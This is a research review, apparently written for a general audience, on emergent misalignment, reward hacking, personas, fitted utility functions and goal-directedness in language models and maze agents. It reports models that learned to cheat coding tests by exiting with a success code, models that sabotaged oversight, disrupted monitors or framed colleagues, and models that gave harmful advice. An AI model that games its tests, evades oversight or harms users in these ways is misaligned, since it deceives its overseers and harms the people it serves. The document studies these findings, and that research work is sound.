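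The model had seen documents describing all the biases, so it might simply have learned to do whatever they described. In a stricter test, the prompt included a news article attributing a new bias either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model motivated by high reward scores should follow the article more often when it concerns a reward model. In the original experiment, on Anthropic's Haiku model, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

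Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for a common cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. One feature was active both when the model read the documents about biases and when it added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. But the feature also responds to chemistry, and the researchers did not report whether changing it would change the habits.

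Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained an add-on that makes altered models describe what they have learned (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026). The Llama model reported 16 of its 52 habits with the add-on and 2 without it, but it never reported the aim of scoring well with reward models. This is weak evidence that the model had no such aim, because the add-on had learned to report only one behaviour per model.

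Most of the answers used to make the DPO data came from a model that had been told to pursue the motive. The experiment is therefore evidence that a motive can spread from some habits to others, but it doesn't show whether separate habits would merge into a motive that nobody had specified.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict it.

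The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Most of the model's answers were therefore not harmful, even on the questions chosen to bring out the effect.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the code in the second control was identical, the difference in results must come from what the request implied about the code.

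*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the effect in several other settings. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment than training on insecure code did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only one number and gives the model no harmful text to copy. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reverse the misalignment, bringing the rate of harmful answers close to zero.

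These models have a broad tendency, but it is less clear that they have one motive. Wang and colleagues found that the kind of misbehaviour depended on the training dataset. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. A model can also answer a question badly without pursuing an outcome over time, so these tests can reveal a nasty character without showing that the model has a goal.

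### Learning to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that they could cheat on. One way to cheat was to exit the program with a success code before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat, known as reward hacking, also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. The reward depended on passing the coding tests and did not favour this wider misbehaviour.

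As with insecure code, the effect depended on framing. Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misbehaviour fell substantially when the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. In one version, the models learned about the tricks from synthetic documents and then trained on coding problems. Both Olmo models learned to cheat this way, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from four runs. The average also includes tests not listed here.

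| Run | Betley and colleagues' questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Frame Colleague accounts for most of the increase, and two runs of the same model could differ widely on it. Some of the misbehaviour may not come from cheating. Training on the documents raised the average for two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, and a 7B model trained without the chance to cheat also became slightly more misaligned.

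Golechha and colleagues penalized a model for moving away from its starting point. The model still cheated, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and it misbehaved less elsewhere. The same cheating can evidently come with different amounts of change in the model's other behavior.

Wang and colleagues' results were narrower still. Their models learned to cheat on real coding problems and scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that a model could learn to cheat from an SFT dataset in which only 1% of the examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the cheating and spread it to other tasks.

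How developers supply the framing also seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment when the model later learned to cheat. A general belief that cheating is fine may have less effect than permission given in the task itself.

### Is a broad trait simpler than a narrow habit?

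One explanation is that "give harmful answers" is easier to learn than "give harmful answers about medicine and good ones about everything else". If so, the narrow rule should be harder to train into a model, and the model should lose it once the training pressure toward it stops.

*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, an earlier report on the same work as the survey of experts, tested both predictions. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. The researchers then added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. But this narrow solution needed a larger change to the weights, had a higher loss on the medical data and got worse faster when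 the researchers added noise. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned.

In a comment on the report, one of the researchers suggests why a model could do better on medical data by being harmful everywhere. A narrowly harmful model has to recognize medical questions, and the researcher's suggestion is that its occasional failures add a lot to its loss. Suppose a broadly harmful model gives each training answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. A narrow model gives 0.9 when it recognizes the question, which happens 95% of the time, and 0.01 when it doesn't. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.33, because the logarithmic loss rises steeply at low probabilities. A reader doubts that a capable model would often fail to recognize a medical question.

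The way the researchers made the data may also favour the broad solution. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and a reader pointed out that a model should learn such an instruction more easily than the same instruction with an added condition. Bad advice from other sources might generalise less.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) varied the learning schedule to search for a narrower solution. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the simplicity explanation, but doesn't explain why harmfulness in general should be simple for a language model to represent.

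### Choosing among characters

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to imitate many people and fictional characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the "Assistant". On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious or careless person in general. Training on flawed code requested for a security class would not have this effect, because someone who writes it is just being helpful.

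The explanation therefore predicts the effect of framing, which simplicity alone does not. It also predicts that the relevant representations exist before the harmful training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the second prediction. It extracted directions for character traits from the activity of models early in pretraining. Adding these directions to the activity of the finished models still changed how strongly those models expressed the traits.

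Wang and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after harmful training and looked for features that had become more active. Increasing the activity of one such feature made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the harmfully trained models. In pretraining text, this "toxic persona" feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Changing single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal.

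Nadaf tested whether the harmful training depends on such a representation. He ran Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on identical answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference in the model's activity between the two prompts gave a small set of directions for recklessness, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any harmful training.

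In the removal experiment, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so it may have stayed aligned only because the training failed. Nadaf found stronger evidence when he spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, which caused more broad misalignment. This fits the idea that each example is evidence about a character, since recklessness in four fields suggests a reckless person more strongly than recklessness in one field does.

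Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original framing effect. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. He did find the expected difference in the first training update, where insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers. These results all come from one model with 14 billion weights.

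The character explanation fits the results for human-written text less easily. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents associated with these features did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. Perhaps the model learns something about the Assistant only from the second format. Yet *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that the Assistant can pick up traits from third-person stories about human characters, which don't describe the Assistant either. How closely the characters resemble the Assistant may matter more than the format.

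According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), earlier researchers found that training models on invalid solutions to maths problems made them more inclined towards "evil", even though people who get a sum wrong are usually just mistaken. The study itself found that training a model against its beliefs can induce misalignment. This may explain the earlier result, because a character who knows the right answer and gives a wrong one is dishonest.

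Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain a model's behaviour. The underlying network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only as a means to them. Someone could then understand the character perfectly and still misjudge the system.

### Misbehaviour that depends on cues

Even a change of character need not apply everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment varied greatly from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If the effect is a set of separate responses to particular contexts, the model should misbehave mostly on prompts that resemble the training data.

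Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. The model appeared aligned in ordinary tests, where under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as a Python string, although the questions had nothing to do with code. They trained another model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when the user's message was about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the message mentioned a fishing trip.

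Later training on good examples made the coding prompt much less likely to trigger misaligned answers, but didn't eliminate its effect. After 10,000 such examples, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the prompt, about ten times the rate without it.

The same tests weaken the evidence from framing. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the insecure code looked aligned in ordinary tests. But when the question came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

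Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behavior they are meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless ones. When asked for its name in the format used in those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this answer when the model was tested without a system prompt. But when the researchers used the same instruction at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the answer in some runs.

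These results count against a single motive that is active in every conversation. They are compatible with a model that has learned several characters and uses the prompt to choose between them, which Dubiński and colleagues call "conditional personas". They also fit the simplicity explanation. If all the training examples are harmful, learning when to be harmful does not reduce the loss. It does once the data also include good answers, because being harmful everywhere raises the loss on those. So whether training produces a broad trait or a local one may depend on how much contrast the data contain.

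### One reward, several goals

In 2023, Mini and colleagues had already found the opposite effect in a much smaller, maze-solving network. It had learned from a single reward, yet it headed for the cheese in some mazes and for the top right corner in others. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict which it would do, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path. Seeing cheese nearby seemed to activate the tendency to seek it. The pattern mostly held in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other regions.

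The cheese-seeking also had no single source. Editing all 11 channels that tracked the cheese redirected the network only slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than either. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contained other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

A network need not represent the intended goal at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. The results suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. One possible reason for the difference is that the maze network had to locate the cheese, which moved around within its corner, while a CoinRun agent could get its reward just by running to the end.

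Newer maze experiments suggest that narrow rewards can also leave an agent with fairly orderly preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour. Most of the agents were then trained on a different target. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, including shapes and colours it had never seen, and found that a single score for each object predicted most of the agent's choices.

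Those scores depended on the whole history of training. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first target, even when the new target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and put much less value on the second target's new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what an agent preferred. Brown and Young studied the agents' choices, not their internal workings, so an orderly ranking might come from one stored set of values or from several mechanisms like those in the cheese network.

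## Do language models choose as if they had one goal?

Brown and Young could predict most of their maze agents' choices from a single score for each object. Researchers have tried to do the same for language models, with scores for outcomes described in words. If one set of scores predicts a model's choices across many situations, that is evidence that its choices are coherent, but not that it was trained on a single objective or has an internal aim.

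### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

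They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility and a variance around that average, as if the language model valued the outcome slightly differently each time. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((average of x − average of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a number. It is 0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Suppose x, y and z have averages of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. If it chose x over z only 60% of the time and the other two figures stayed at 84%, no averages and variances could fit all three.

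Fitted utilities matched the models' choices better as the models became more capable. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They conclude that language models develop value systems of their own as they grow.

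Some of these values are disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this ratio by fitting a curve of the form utility = a × ln(number) + b to each kind of outcome. If a is 1 for lives saved in two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there has the same utility as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o may still deny such a preference if asked directly.

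One of their results counts against coherence. They offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum up to five years later, and its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve. Larger models' choices fitted hyperbolic curves better and exponential curves worse. Hyperbolic discounting leads to preference reversals, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model of many learning units, so larger models may be less consistent over time. The experiment could not show a reversal directly, because the smaller sum was always available immediately.

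Averaging over both orders also hides a kind of inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent between them.

### Making an outcome better by degrees

Numbers that fit a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes may not predict its choices about new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They kept 100 ladders after checks by human reviewers and another language model, GPT-5.5.

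They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version. A sequence of rates such as 10, 30, 50, 50, 70, 80 and 90% passes this test, but a single drop from 50 to 45% would make it fail. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the sequences passed. The table gives the percentages for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

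| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

When the researchers showed the models two versions from the same ladder, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which version was better. A model could thus have cyclic preferences, preferring version 5 to version 4, version 4 to some other statement, and that statement to version 5.

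Reasoning made five of the six models more consistent but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both settings. With reasoning, the average pass rate was 89% for ladders about life and species but only 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text.

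These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. A sequence passes only if all six steps hold, so if the steps failed independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that each step held about 92% of the time. Neighbouring versions are also meant to be close in value, whereas three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot. A model with slightly unstable values would therefore form few cycles among the random outcomes and many along the ladders.

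Many of the drops probably come from how the models respond to particular wordings rather than from chance. Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

The pass rate is a poor way to rank models, though, because a model also passes if its choices don't change at all. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices also changed relatively little from version to version. They showed a statistically reliable trend in 58% of its sequences, the lowest figure for any configuration. The GLM-4.5 base model, which had only been pretrained, showed a reliable trend in 87% of its sequences but had a pass rate of 10%. Its scores came from exact probabilities instead of counted choices, so even a tiny drop would count as a failure.

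Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models they tested. Both have since had successors, whose choices may be more or less consistent.

### Labels, order and irrelevant options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster tested how models' choices respond to changes that should make no difference. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. All had to answer with a single label, without reasoning first.

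A language model gives every candidate next token a score, and at the standard setting its probability of picking a token is proportional to e raised to that score. If "A" scores 1 point higher than "B", the odds of the model picking "A" over "B" are about 2.7 to 1. Economists use the same formula to describe choices by people whose utilities contain random noise. Researchers have to estimate a person's utilities from choices, but they can read an open-weight model's scores directly.

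All 12 models favoured a portfolio whenever it had both higher returns and lower risk than the alternative. Eleven models chose consistently among three portfolios at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

Given two identical portfolios, nine of the models put more than 95% of the probability, on average, on one label. This bias could decide a close choice between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster corrected for it in their other tests by showing each pair in both orders.

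They then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, but it shifted them in every model. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a 5.6-fold change in the odds, for example from 2:1 to about 11:1. The change was 15-fold for Gemma 4 31B and only 1.2-fold for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's result may be less impressive than it looks, because the model also responded least to differences in return, and weak preferences leave little room for large shifts.

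The same portfolio stays in first place when the preference for it changes from 2:1 to 11:1. The models' rankings were therefore more stable than the strength of their preferences. A utility function has to represent both accurately, because the strength of an agent's preferences determines which gambles it should accept.

Even so, a simple utility function described many of the choices fairly well:

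utility = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

A higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, while another has 12% and 30%. With Qwen3 8B's β of 0.0031, their utilities are 7.1 and 8.8, so the riskier one scores higher. With Ministral 3 8B's β of 0.0114, the utilities are 4.7 and 0.1, so the safer one does. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, and its choices closely matched both targets. Developers can evidently train a model to make a consistent trade-off between risk and return, at least for one narrow kind of decision.

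### When written principles conflict

Developers try to settle broader trade-offs in documents called model specifications, which set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts between the principles in these documents. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and used language models to write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Following this instruction conflicts with giving good business advice.

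They collected answers from 12 models, including Claude 4 Opus, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models disagreed widely on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests. Some of the differences were between developers. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini models tended to put emotional depth first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

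Five of the models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow a published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five, judged whether each answer complied with the specification. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they agreed most, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule. For example, one principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information, so the model may break a rule whether it helps with a borderline request or refuses.

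The judges often disagreed as well. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68 to 77% of answers. In one case, the model refused a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the specification, but Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed. Some of the failures may therefore reflect how the judges read the rules rather than contradictions in the rules.

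This evidence is mainly about the training objective. A list of principles doesn't define a single objective until someone decides how to weigh them against each other. If developers leave that weighing to AI judges that read the principles differently, the same answer could earn different rewards. Zhang and colleagues compared models with each other, so their results don't establish that any one model is incoherent. Each could be applying its own trade-offs consistently.

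### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

A model's ranking of outcomes might affect little besides its answers to questions about those outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models produce better work when the reward is something they prefer. The seven models tested included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus.

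They first fitted utilities in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues, for policies and for saving the lives of different animals and of people from different nationalities and religious groups. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that each task was part of a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt offered an outcome the model ranked high and the other an outcome it ranked low. A panel of three language models, which wasn't shown what either prompt had offered, picked the better entry.

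Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts to check that the models could do better or worse on these tasks. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first prompt won, excluding ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
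| Funds a harmful cause | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no clear difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. What the sponsor would fund did affect the models, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose.

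One explanation is that the models try to do good work whoever benefits, as a translator might take equal care over documents for two charities while preferring one of them. Such a model could still have real preferences, but it would not be maximizing the fitted utility function, because better work would have made the preferred outcome more likely. The models may also not have believed the sponsor was real, although they might then have ignored the harmful causes too.

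The preferences may still influence other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that earlier work by Slama and colleagues found models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks. Mazeika and colleagues' open questions also fit this pattern, since they tested what a model would choose and not how hard it would work for it. A fitted utility function may predict a model's opinions and advice without being an internal goal that guides everything the model does.

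### Are the errors consistent?

Failures are another kind of evidence, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Total error is the variance plus the square of the bias, and they call variance's share of this total "error-incoherence".

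Suppose a model writes code that has to pass two tests. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, and the error is the average squared distance of the scores from 1.

| Over many attempts, the model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always passes test 1 and fails test 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| passes each test half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| passes each test 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

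The first two models make equally large errors, but only the first makes them consistently. The third is the best of the three and has the highest error-incoherence.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to repair real software, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would resist being shut down. On every task, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took.

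Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a higher share of variance than the shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the share in all of them except Sonnet 4. Reasoning that runs long on its own evidently differs from extra reasoning that a user asks for.

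As the Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions, but on the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose slightly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to copy the steps of a program searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance's share of the error rose.

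Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. In the second row of the table, averaging five attempts would lower the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and its share of the error from 50% to 17%. Averaging works for answers to a question but rarely for actions in the world, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that their measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. By their measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a model that makes only tiny errors is highly incoherent if those errors are almost entirely variance. RobertM also points out that bias can come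 from a lack of ability. The small networks that failed to copy the search program, for example, were not pursuing some other goal.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that he would still prefer a model with mostly inconsistent errors, because any unwanted behaviour would be less likely to recur across copies or over time. A model that secretly schemed against its developers would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, so its scheming would show up as bias. He accepts that the evidence on size is complex but considers the effect of length extremely robust. Another author conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

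Sohl-Dickstein's point about scheming holds only if the model schemes in most attempts. If it deliberately sabotages a test in 1 of 100 attempts and passes the rest, variance accounts for 99% of the error. Random failures at the same rate would give the same figure. We can't tell whether errors come from a goal just from how consistent they are.

The finding about length has a separate weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then lead to more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

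### Comparing actions with beliefs

To tell a wrong goal from a mistake, an observer needs some idea of what the agent believes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines what OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B believes while it navigates a maze. The model received a text map of the maze and instructions to move to a marked square, one step at a time.

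The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The maps were imprecise, especially about walls, but they placed the agent and the target within two squares of their true positions on average.

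About 82% of the model's moves were the best available on its reconstructed map. Even among the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on that map. These moves look like attempts to reach the target by an agent with an inaccurate map, like the pizza drone with a mislabelled highway. Some of the matches must be luck, however, because a random move is among the best on a map a quarter of the time if one direction is best, and half the time if two are equally good.

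It is also unclear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves. When the researchers replaced the activity in single layers, at the places where they had read the map, the model's moves did not change. Its moves changed only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only where the model read the maze or was about to answer. The case for an internal aim is therefore weaker in this model than in the cheese-seeking maze network, where Mini and colleagues could often redirect the agent by editing one value.

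The target also came from the prompt, so the experiment tests how well the model adopts a given goal, not whether it has one of its own. It usually adopted the goal well. In mazes where it had to fetch a key to open a door, it always reached the target. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key 17% of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. The researchers suspect that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association.

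## What does it take to say that an AI system has a goal?

The language model that kept picking up a useless key behaved as if it wanted the key. Two researchers could agree about every move it made and every pattern inside its network, yet disagree about whether it had that goal, because people mean different things by "goal". Some define a goal as whatever best predicts a system's behaviour. Others define it as an internal state that steers behaviour, or as what learning shaped the system to bring about.

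The common claim that a chatbot "wants to please its users" is a good test case. Suppose developers trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning with separate rewards for high user ratings, correct answers and brevity.

### A goal as the best prediction of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his line that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This view is called interpretationism. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes it as requiring that the beliefs and desires form a coherent and fairly simple set that successfully predicts what the system does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to chatbots in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025).

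We attribute goals to people and animals in much this way, usually without knowing anything about their neurons. The view also rules out goals that don't help predict behavior. For example, it is hard to see what saying that a system "wants to please" would add if it never helped anyone predict an answer.

An observer could test the claim that an AI system has a goal in cases where a simpler explanation, such as a habit, predicts different behavior. Suppose a model often praises people's work. If this is only a habit, the model will praise a bad poem whoever wrote it, but if its goal is to please people, it will praise the poem for a nervous beginner and criticize it for a poet who enjoys harsh reviews.

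Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this kind of predictability for beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about every case. Some questions asked how likely the disease was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test. They inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief from one kind of answer, then used it to predict the other kind. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second inferred number did not detectably improve the predictions.

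Many of the decisions came in equivalent versions. One told the model to act if the event was at least 33% likely. Another offered a bet that won 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't, which breaks even at the same probability. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the question was a bet, but the strongest model showed almost no such effect.

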